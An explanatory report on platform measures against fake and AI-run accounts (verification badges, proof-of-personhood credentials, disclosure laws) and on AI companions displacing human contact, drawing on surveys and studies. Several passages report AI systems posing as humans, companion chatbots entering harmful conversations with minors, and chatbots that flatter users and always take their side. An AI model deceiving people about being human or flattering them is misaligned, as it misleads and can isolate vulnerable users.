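In November 2026 LinkedIn extended the approach to comments. It now ranks suspected AI comments lower and notifies authors only about comments it thinks they will care about. Views of slop comments fell by more than 20% in tests, according to Hutchinson's *LinkedIn cracks down on AI-generated comments* (2026).

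However, the detection company GPTZero still flagged more than 40% of LinkedIn posts as AI-generated in December, about twice the rate for social media overall, according to Hutchinson's *More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated* (2026). This figure isn't comparable with Pangram's from July, so the two can't show a trend. The high rate is consistent with LinkedIn's choice to hide AI posts from strangers but leave them online.

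Substack instead lets readers check for AI writing themselves. Rogelberg reports that in July the platform added a Pangram feature that lets people scan a post or comment for an estimate of how much AI helped to write it.

### Checking who is behind an account

Software that judges text can't establish whether an account has a real owner, so platforms have added identity checks. LinkedIn members can show a government ID to an outside company, Clear or Persona, or confirm an email address at their employer or university, according to CXR's *LinkedIn turns identity into infrastructure* (2025). They then get a badge. In September 2026, LinkedIn began testing verification by former colleagues, who confirm that someone worked where they claim. It also let companies remove people who falsely list themselves as employees.

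To prevent abuse, only a verified member who has been connected to the person for at least a year can vouch. *LinkedIn додає нові інструменти для боротьби з фальшивими профілями* (Сизов, 2026), in Ukrainian, relays these rules and LinkedIn's count of 115 million verified members from an interview with TechCrunch. That is about 9% of registered members, but many registered members rarely visit. CXR estimates that about 300 million people use the site each month. If every verified member were among them, they would make up 38% of monthly users.

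As long as most people have no badge, lacking one proves little. Members may also hide a badge they have earned. But Hutchinson suggests in *LinkedIn expands verifications* (2026) that if enough people verify, others may start to wonder about those who show no badge. This is the full disclosure principle, and it would make a voluntary check feel compulsory.

Reddit took a narrower approach. On 25 March 2026 its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that permitted automated accounts would carry an "[App]" label and that Reddit would ask some other accounts to prove that a human was behind them, according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). Most users will never see this request because it goes to accounts that show signs of automation. Reddit may restrict those that fail, as Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*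 explains. An AI persona that posts at a human pace may therefore never be tested.

Dating apps have gone furthest in verifying their users. Tinder's Face Check requires new users in several countries to record a short video selfie. Software checks that the selfie shows a live person who matches the profile's photos, and flags a face that appears on several accounts, according to Biometric Update's *Match Group making face liveness mandatory for US Tinder users*. Global Dating Insights' *Tinder Rolls Out Mandatory Face Check for New UK Users* (2026) reports that Tinder extended the requirement to new British users in March 2026.

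Global Dating Insights' *Tinder sees 60% drop in bad actors after Face ID launch* reports that, according to Tinder's owner, Match Group, users saw over 60% fewer potentially deceptive profiles after the change and reported over 40% fewer incidents with them. These are the company's own early results, and it decides which profiles look deceptive. The fall in users' reports is better evidence because it doesn't rely on the company's software to spot fakes. If that fall lasts, it weakens Doucet's dating example, in which men stop believing that any match is real. It might also lead to more in-person dates, because people are more willing to meet someone whose photos they trust.

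The table compares what each check can establish.

| Check | What the person does | What passing shows |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn ID badge | Shows a government ID | The ID matches the profile's owner |
| LinkedIn work badge | Confirms a work or university email | The owner has used that mailbox |
| LinkedIn vouching | Asks colleagues to confirm a job | Verified members support the claim |
| Reddit passkey | Unlocks a phone or security key | Someone probably acted on the device, but one person could do this for many accounts |
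| Tinder Face Check | Records a video selfie | A live person matches the photos |

### How a proof-of-personhood credential works

A passkey protects privacy but can't show that two accounts belong to two people. A passport can, but it reveals a name. A proof-of-personhood credential is meant to establish that each account has a different human owner without revealing who any of them is. World ID, from Sam Altman's company World, is the best-known example. Designs differ, but a typical one works like this:

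1. **Enrolment.** The person visits the issuer's equipment. World uses an Orb, a camera that scans the eyes.
2. **Checking for duplicates.** The issuer turns the scan into a code and compares it with the codes of everyone who has already enrolled. It refuses anyone who matches.
3. **Issuing.** The person's phone creates a secret number, k, and keeps it. The issuer adds a public value derived from k to its list of enrolled people.
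4. **Proving.** When a site asks for proof, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a calculation which shows that the phone holds the secret behind one of the entries on the list, without revealing which entry.
5. **Counting.** The phone also sends a tag, t = H(k, s), where s identifies the site and H is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.

The tag stops one person from opening a thousand accounts. The same k and s always give the same t, so a site that receives the same tag twice can tell that both accounts use the same credential. Each site has a different s and gets a different tag, so sites can't compare tags to track someone from one to another.

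Tinder began offering a World ID badge worldwide in April 2026, after a trial in Japan. Mobile ID World's *World ID Verified-Human Badge Goes Global on Tinder* (2026) reports that the badge is optional and that Tinder receives proof that a unique person is behind the account, but no eye scan. AllMind's *Tinder and Zoom offer 'proof of humanity' eye-scans to combat AI* reports that World says it has verified 18 million people, who have used the credential 450 million times, an average of 25 times each. LinkedIn has verified more than six times as many people.

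Enrolment is one of the few points where distrust of online accounts sends people somewhere in person, though only to look into a camera.

The credential doesn't show that its owner is honest or is the one typing. The tag doesn't depend on who writes the messages, so a person can enrol, link the credential to an account and hand the account to a chatbot or a buyer. The site also has to trust the issuer, which could add invented people to its list. The credential mainly helps by making fake accounts more expensive to run. Doucet's operator would need a thousand people's help to run a thousand accounts, and each of them could demand payment or expose the scheme.

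### Rented profiles

Some people sell that help. Indicator found more than half a dozen companies that send sales messages through LinkedIn profiles rented from their real owners. Caiden Glasier, who ran Inmailers, advertised "ID-verified accounts (attractive women)" and said his company used a mix of AI and automation to write the messages, manage the inboxes and book the sales calls.

People relax when they see a verification badge, so a check that stops most fakes can make the remaining ones more convincing.

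Renting profiles is still much harder to expand than buying codes for 11 cents, especially if the platform limits how much each account can send. LinkedIn reportedly allows 100 to 150 messages a week, so sending 10,000 in a month would take 16 to 23 profiles, and an operator has to find an owner for each. But Inmailers claimed to have bypassed the limit and to send 400 messages a day from each account, which would let one profile send all 10,000 in 25 days. Verification restricts the number of accounts, but platforms also need a working limit on messages to restrict how many strangers each account can bother.

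A verified member can also publish AI text without failing any of these checks, as many people on LinkedIn already do under their own names. An AI clone like Ratliff's could answer messages from a verified account all day, and the badge would still correctly identify the owner.

### What proof costs in privacy

Alexander worried more that companies and governments would use bots as an excuse to strip people of their privacy than that filters would fail. LinkedIn's identity checks have already caused this kind of trouble. TechSpective describes a controversy that broke in February 2026 over the company's verification partner, though it accepts that LinkedIn has a real problem with fakes.

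Stored identity documents also attract thieves. In October 2025 Discord, one of the places where O'Sullivan and Mollick expect people to take refuge, said that a breach at an outside supplier might have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. Users had sent in the photos to appeal against decisions about their age. The theft of an iris scan would be harder to remedy than the theft of a passport, because the person cannot get a new iris.

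Reddit has tried to avoid collecting such material, since many of its users write under pseudonyms about things they wouldn't put under their own names. According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*, Huffman promised that Reddit won't learn users' real identities from any checking service it uses, and that the service won't learn what they do on Reddit. The company started with passkeys and face recognition on the user's own device, and is considering eye scans and government IDs. Laws that require age checks are pushing it towards stronger proof, whatever happens with bots.

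### Laws on disclosing bots

Lawmakers have tried to make the people who run bots responsible for disclosing them. Since July 2019, California has banned using an undisclosed bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The Zurich researchers were not selling anything or trying to influence votes, so a law like this would not have stopped their experiment.

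Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of AI systems meant to deal directly with people to design them so that, unless it is obvious, people learn they are dealing with AI by the start of the first interaction. Providers must also add marks that software can read to AI-made text, images, audio and video. A 2026 amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add these marks. Organisations must disclose any deepfakes they publish, as well as any AI-written text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

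Much of the content on LinkedIn falls outside these rules. The duty to disclose AI-written text doesn't apply when a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility, and the marking duty exempts tools that only help with standard editing. A consultant who asks a chatbot to polish a post about leadership therefore doesn't have to disclose it.

Enforcement is harder still, because an operator who hides behind rented profiles has already decided to deceive people and may live outside the EU. Even large platforms often failed to label AI-made images and videos when Indicator tested them with hundreds of examples in 2025, and a further audit in March 2026 still found gaps. Because AI labels can make unlabelled posts nearby seem more authentic, a labelling law could make scammers who ignore it more believable.

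## AI companions in place of people

Labels and identity checks help people who want to know whether an account is human, but they make no difference to someone who knows that an AI companion is a machine and still prefers talking to it over a person.

### Why people might choose a machine

Most people have few followers online, so most of their posts get little response. In *Social media of the future will be human-to-AI, not human-to-human* (Inverted Passion), the blogger Paras Chopra calls this the "bootstrap problem", because someone who gets no replies has no reason to keep posting. An AI system can provide hundreds of personalities that reply at once to anything, at any hour. Chopra expects that most people will come to value these replies and that everyone will eventually be a star in their own online bubble.

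Someone may choose to post to an AI even if they value human replies more, because the AI always answers. Suppose a reply from a person is worth 10 to someone who posts, and a reply from an AI is worth 3. If people answer one post in five, posting to them is worth 2 on average, so the AI is the better choice. People are the better choice only when they answer more than 30% of posts.

Fake accounts can make AI companions more appealing, because people who are suspicious of strangers reply less often to the real ones. Distrust could therefore lead some people, especially newcomers without friends on a site, to an AI companion rather than to face-to-face contact.

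Mark Zuckerberg made the commercial case for AI companions in a 2025 podcast, saying that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants "something like 15" (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). According to Quartz, he was probably referring to a 2023 Pew survey, in which 40% of American adults had three or fewer friends and 38% had five or more, so the typical adult had four. Pixel Envy's *Meta’s A.I. Television* instead traces the number to a 2021 survey by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

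Zuckerberg's broader point about unmet demand has better support. Brookings' *What happens when AI chatbots replace real human connection* reports that the share of American adults with no close friends rose from 3% in 1990 to 12% in 2021, and that 40% want to be closer to the friends they have. Asked whether AI would replace in-person connections, Zuckerberg answered "probably not", because physical contact is better in many ways. Fortune (2025) reports that Justin McLeod, chief executive of the dating app Hinge, objected that AI friends undermine human connection and compared them to fatty food. Both men have a commercial interest in selling products to lonely people.

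Companies also benefit from providing companionship themselves. A social network depends on people who post, and its most popular creators can demand payment or move to a rival, which AI characters cannot do. In 2025 Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI all launched feeds of AI-made video, extending the same idea to entertainment. AI characters do hold some users' attention. Brookings reports that people who used Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, spent an average of 93 minutes a day on it in 2024.

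In *Get a Real Friend*, an essay in *The Atlantic*, Beres (2025) discusses the growing use of chatbots for companionship alongside the decline in socialising, and worries most about children. Both trends are real, but Americans' face-to-face time had already fallen steeply before ChatGPT existed, so people may be turning to chatbots partly because they see less of one another.

Chopra also expects influencers to hold more events in person, because the physical world will increasingly be the only place where they can prove they are human. This could happen without most people having more company. Someone who spends one evening a year at a favourite influencer's event and talks to AI on all the others would fit both of his predictions. He expected audio and video to remain signs of a real person for longer than text, but voices have since become easy to clone.

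### Why the label doesn't put people off

Part of Chopra's argument relies on bots passing for humans. He asks what will happen to people who care only about likes and comments and can't tell who sent them. The argument that AI companions could replace people doesn't depend on this deception, because users know they are talking to an AI. The lemons problem doesn't arise either, since they aren't trying to work out which of many senders is real.

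*When Nobody Around Is Real* (Yu, Wu and Lan, 2026) describes a theory from the 1990s that helps to explain why people want company from something they know is a program. In experiments, people applied social habits such as politeness to computers without thinking about it. Jaime Banks, a Syracuse University professor quoted in Newsday, says that chatbots give off social cues, and that some people talk about them as they would about taking the dog to the park.

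Users mostly mention convenience and the absence of judgement. In a 2026 survey by Elon University, in North Carolina, one person called AI "an entity with no schedule conflicts" and another said it was easier to ask AI about family and relationships because it didn't judge (Imagining the Digital Future Center, *From the 2026 survey*, 2026). Ari Schlesinger, a computer scientist at the University of Georgia, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that people have found an "incredibly easy, seemingly zero-conflict" way to meet their needs.

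Labeling a reply as AI still has some effect. Yu and colleagues cite an earlier study by Yin and others in which people felt less supported once they knew a reply came from AI. But such a reply can still be better than no reply.

### A week on Social.AI

Social.AI is close to a working model of Chopra's prediction. It looks like an ordinary social network, except that the user is the only human on it. Users choose the kinds of followers they want, such as supporters, haters or pessimists, and AI agents reply to their posts within moments.

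Yu and colleagues studied the app in two ways. First, they collected 883 public comments about it from Reddit, Twitter, Instagram, YouTube, Apple's App Store and news sites, leaving out those by its founder. Two researchers sorted the comments independently and agreed closely. They found 238 that raised risks and only 36 that described feeling supported. The most common fear, in 86 comments, was that bots would drown out humans online. Only 15 comments raised the worry most relevant to whether AI will replace human company, that it would weaken real-life relationships.

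Public reaction to the app was mixed, with 96 short verdicts in favour and 67 against. One person explained the appeal by saying they felt lonely on similar networks of real people "because no one responds". Another had given up every social network except Reddit because the rest were "just bots, AI content, mindless idiots, and political division". That person had left platforms partly because of fakes, which fits the forecast, but had stayed on social media.

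Next, the researchers asked 20 people to use the app every day for a week and keep a diary. They recruited participants through an American university and the participants' own contacts, and gave each a $10 gift card. Thirteen were aged 18 to 24, and none had used Social.AI before.

At first, many enjoyed it. One wrote that the flood of replies made him feel "like a celebrity". Others got useful advice about restaurants, exercise or careers, and a participant under exam stress found the replies encouraging. But the researchers counted 148 negative remarks and 75 positive ones in the diaries. More than half of the negative remarks were about sameness. Replies arrived all at once, repeated one another almost word for word and mostly agreed with the user, even when the user had asked for critics. The bots didn't talk to one another, so there was nothing to read unless the user posted.

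By the fifth day, one man felt sad talking to "an empty set of bots" and lonelier than if he hadn't used the app. Another participant felt pressured because the bots kept asking whether she had followed up on earlier posts. A third felt guilty that so many replies were being generated for his amusement.

Many commenters saw the bots as a threat to society, but the users who kept diaries mostly didn't, partly because they could close the app whenever they liked. These users responded to the bots socially, with pleasure and guilt, then grew bored or disappointed. Some said that talking to the bots had made them keener to socialise in the real world.

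In the diaries, the pleasure of a large audience wore off within a week, which is evidence against Chopra's prediction that instant replies will satisfy most people. But the study followed only a few people, and the researchers had asked them to try the app. The commenters who complained that no human ever answered them have more reason to stay on such an app than these participants did. A company could also fix some of the faults by having the agents reply at different times, argue with one another and say less, roughly as Yu and colleagues recommend.

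### Meta's AI characters

Meta offers the same idea to a much larger audience through its AI Studio, where users can make characters for others to talk to. The press has received these characters poorly. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Thinks You Don't Have Enough Friends* criticises Zuckerberg for saying that society hasn't yet found the value in AI girlfriends and therapists when, in its reporter's view, Meta already hosts "deceptive and harmful" companions.

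Labeling a character as AI does not rule out deception, because a user who knows it is AI can still believe its false claims about its abilities or knowledge.

Children are the main concern. Researchers at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media posed as 14-year-olds on the companion apps Character.AI, Nomi and Replika. According to Brookings, the chatbots needed little prompting to enter potentially harmful conversations. Common Sense Media then advised against AI companions for anyone under 18, and Meta has since closed its own AI characters to minors. Such limits may slow the shift from people to AI companions among the young, though they don't cover the general-purpose chatbots that many teenagers use for companionship.

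### How many people use AI for company

Surveys give very different answers, largely because they ask different questions.

In the United States, 10% of adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for company, according to Pew findings reported in Conor O'Sullivan's *AI as a secret confidant* (2026). Among people under 30, 20% use them for support. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) reports that 27% of adult internet users have social or emotional interactions with AI. A third of those, or about 9% of adult internet users, call the AI a friend. The university's category is broad and also includes entertainment and relationship advice, according to its *Elon research on Americans’ use of AI companions*.

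Young people report more use. In November 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published a study based on online surveys of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026) reports that a similar share had an AI companion in an 11-country survey by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. Most of those who had one found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives.

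The highest figure for AI companion use comes from a 2025 survey of American teenagers. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reports that 72% had used one at least once and over half used them regularly. Yet in a Pew survey of teenagers that autumn, only 16% said they used AI for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice (Silberling, 2026, *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*).

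| Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| American adults | Using chatbots for company | 4% |
| American adults | Using chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| American teenagers | Using AI for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| American adults online | Social or emotional interactions with AI | 27% |
| People aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries | Having used AI as a companion | 33% |
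| American teenagers | Having tried an AI companion | 72% |

Only the narrower survey questions help much in measuring whether AI companions replace people, because someone who once tried a companion out of curiosity, or asked a chatbot how to word an apology, has not replaced a friend. Since the questions differ in breadth, comparing their figures by date can't show growth.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* cites a much bolder claim from a 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article, that therapy and companionship together are the most common use of chatbots. This is hard to reconcile with Pew's 4%. It also conflicts with Zhao and colleagues' trial of giving up AI assistants, in which few of the participants' conversations had been about relationships or personal reflection.

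The newest survey of American children, conducted in March by Common Sense Media (2026), found that 86% of 1,204 people aged 9 to 17 used AI and nearly a quarter used it every day. *The New Homework Helper, Counselor And Friend?* (Hews, 2026) reports that 57% of users, or about half of all the children surveyed, had looked to AI for personal information or advice. *How Kids and Teen Actually Use AI* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that 20% of users, and 42% of daily users, would find it hard to stay away from AI. Most of them also use it for schoolwork and entertainment, so they are not necessarily attached to a companion.

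Enthusiasm also varies between countries. Gault reports that about 20% of young people in the United States, Canada and Britain use AI every day, compared with almost 40% in Brazil. Nearly half of Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, but only 12% of those in Poland did. In most countries, people most often rated it "medium".

### Do companions make people lonely, or do lonely people choose them?

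In Gallup's study, people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who didn't. The researchers said they couldn't tell whether loneliness led people to AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explained both.

Companion users could be much lonelier than non-users just because lonely people are more likely to use companions. If 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and half of the lonely ones and a quarter of the others use a companion, there are 325 users, or about a third of the group, as in Gallup's study. Of those users, 150 (46%) are lonely, compared with 150 (22%) of the 675 non-users. Users are about twice as likely to be lonely even though, in this example, the companion has no effect on anyone.

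Evidence suggests that lonely people seek out AI companions. In a report cited by UnHerd, 40% of British children aged 11 to 16 who used chatbots said they did so because they were lonely. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026) reports that a Gallup study linked young people's wellbeing more strongly with safety at home, family finances and supportive relationships than with their online habits.

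Studies that follow the same people over time provide better evidence than a single survey. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies, including a four-week trial of ChatGPT. Brookings reports that the people who had the most emotionally expressive conversations were also lonelier, but again it is unclear whether the conversations made them lonelier or lonelier people were more likely to have them. Only a small minority formed an emotional connection with the chatbot, and they were often its heaviest users.

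At the end of the four weeks, women were slightly less likely than men to socialise with other people. Both groups had been using ChatGPT, so this difference doesn't show that chatbots reduce human contact, though it is often quoted as a sign that they do. To show that ChatGPT reduced socialising, the researchers would have needed a similar group who didn't use it.

Julian De Freitas and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *AI companions reduce loneliness* (*Journal of Consumer Research*, 2025). Yu and colleagues note that the paper also found that Replika users felt closer to their AI companion than to their closest human friends. That doesn't show that the app displaced those friends, because people who feel less close to their friends have more reason to install it.

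An AI companion could also make people feel less lonely while leading them to see fewer people. Loneliness is unpleasant, which gives people a reason to phone someone or go out, and a companion that relieves it may remove that reason. It could equally give a shy person enough confidence to accept an invitation.

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google, reviewed earlier studies in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* and tried to reconcile these possibilities by separating short-term effects from long-term ones. They conclude that companions can relieve loneliness and social anxiety in the short term. Over longer periods, heavy use may make human relationships feel like too much effort, because people argue, get tired and want something in return. Chatbots that always take the user's side may also make people less willing to make up after a quarrel.

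Developers train chatbots partly on how much users like each reply, so the training rewards comforting replies and doesn't account for any social withdrawal that follows. This mechanism is plausible, and it gives companies a reason to build companions that are pleasant in the moment, whatever their effects over a year. But Denton and colleagues describe the withdrawal as a risk, and their review doesn't estimate how many users it affects.

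The clearest experimental result on time with people is still the small rise in in-person interactions that Zhao and colleagues found. Their participants mostly used AI to get things done, so the result only hints at what happens when people lose an AI companion. A direct test would randomly assign lonely people to a companion or some other pastime, follow them for many months and count how often they met others.

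### What companions replace

AI companions reduce in-person contact if people use them instead of seeing friends, but not if they use them instead of watching television.

Character.AI users spent 93 minutes a day on the app, which is too much to have come mostly from in-person socialising. Americans aged 15 to 24 socialise in person for an average of 35 minutes a day. If the app's users were typical of that group and gave up all 35 minutes, the other 58 would still have to come from something else, such as other screens, sleep or homework. People can also type to a chatbot while watching television, so some of the 93 minutes may overlap with other activities.

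Switching from social media to AI-made feeds would mainly replace one kind of solitary entertainment with another, because people spend little of their time on social media with friends' posts. Zuckerberg testified that the share is only 17% on Facebook and 7% on Instagram, according to TheWrap's *Why AI Is the New Social Media*. Someone who moved an hour from Instagram to an AI-made feed would give up about four minutes of friends' posts and 56 minutes of other posts, mostly from strangers and companies.

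Six in ten young people told Gallup that they often or always scroll when they are lonely, and those who scroll found it about as helpful as others found spending time with someone in person. An AI companion competes most directly with scrolling, since people can do either immediately, alone and in bed. Young people with strong in-person friendships were lonely less often, but the quality of online-only friendships made no comparable difference. A companion might therefore make someone feel better for an evening without making them less lonely over a year.

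AI companions are more likely to replace online contact with people than face-to-face contact. In Gallup's study, people with online-only friends were more likely to use AI for companionship, though the researchers couldn't say whether AI added to those friendships or replaced them. Chatbots are best at imitating friends whom people know only through text. The Social.AI commenters who got no replies from humans had little contact to lose, but when they leave those networks, other users lose a possible reader. Among teenagers in general, the change is still small. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* concludes from Pew's 2025 figures that chatbots haven't come close to replacing their social media.

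In-person contact is the hardest to replace, and most teenagers still prefer it. The Express Tribune reports that 67% of teenagers in Common Sense Media's 2025 survey found real conversations more satisfying than AI ones. But a large minority, 31%, found AI conversations at least as satisfying. One 18-year-old said that with AI "you are always right. You're always interesting". By that standard, a friend who gets bored or disagrees offers less, even though a friend's approval is worth having partly because friends sometimes disagree.

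### People who do both

Most young people who have used AI as a companion also have a strong in-person friendship. In Gallup's study, about 93% of young people had at least one such friendship, and 33% had used AI as a companion. Even if all of the 7% without such a friendship had used a companion, the other 26% would have both, so at least about 79% of companion users have a strong in-person friendship.

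This shows overlap, but it doesn't show that the friendships are unaffected. Gallup asked whether people had a strong friendship, and someone could still answer "yes" while spending less time with that friend.

Some people may meet others more because of AI. In Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, 39% of teenagers said that talking to AI had helped them develop social skills they used in real life. They were judging their own skills, though, and practice with AI may not prepare them for people who get bored. But Denton and colleagues cite research in which practising a difficult conversation with AI made people more confident when they had it with a human. They also report that AI companions are most likely to help people who already have a moderate social network and use AI alongside it.

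The risk that AI companions will replace people is therefore concentrated among those with few relationships for a companion to supplement. Gallup found that young people with no strong friendships, in person or online, were much more likely to have no trusted adult outside their family, even after the researchers allowed for country, gender, age and how well they got on with their parents. A companion may be the most attentive listener such a person has, and neither bots on LinkedIn nor distrust of strangers online would give them a friend to visit instead.
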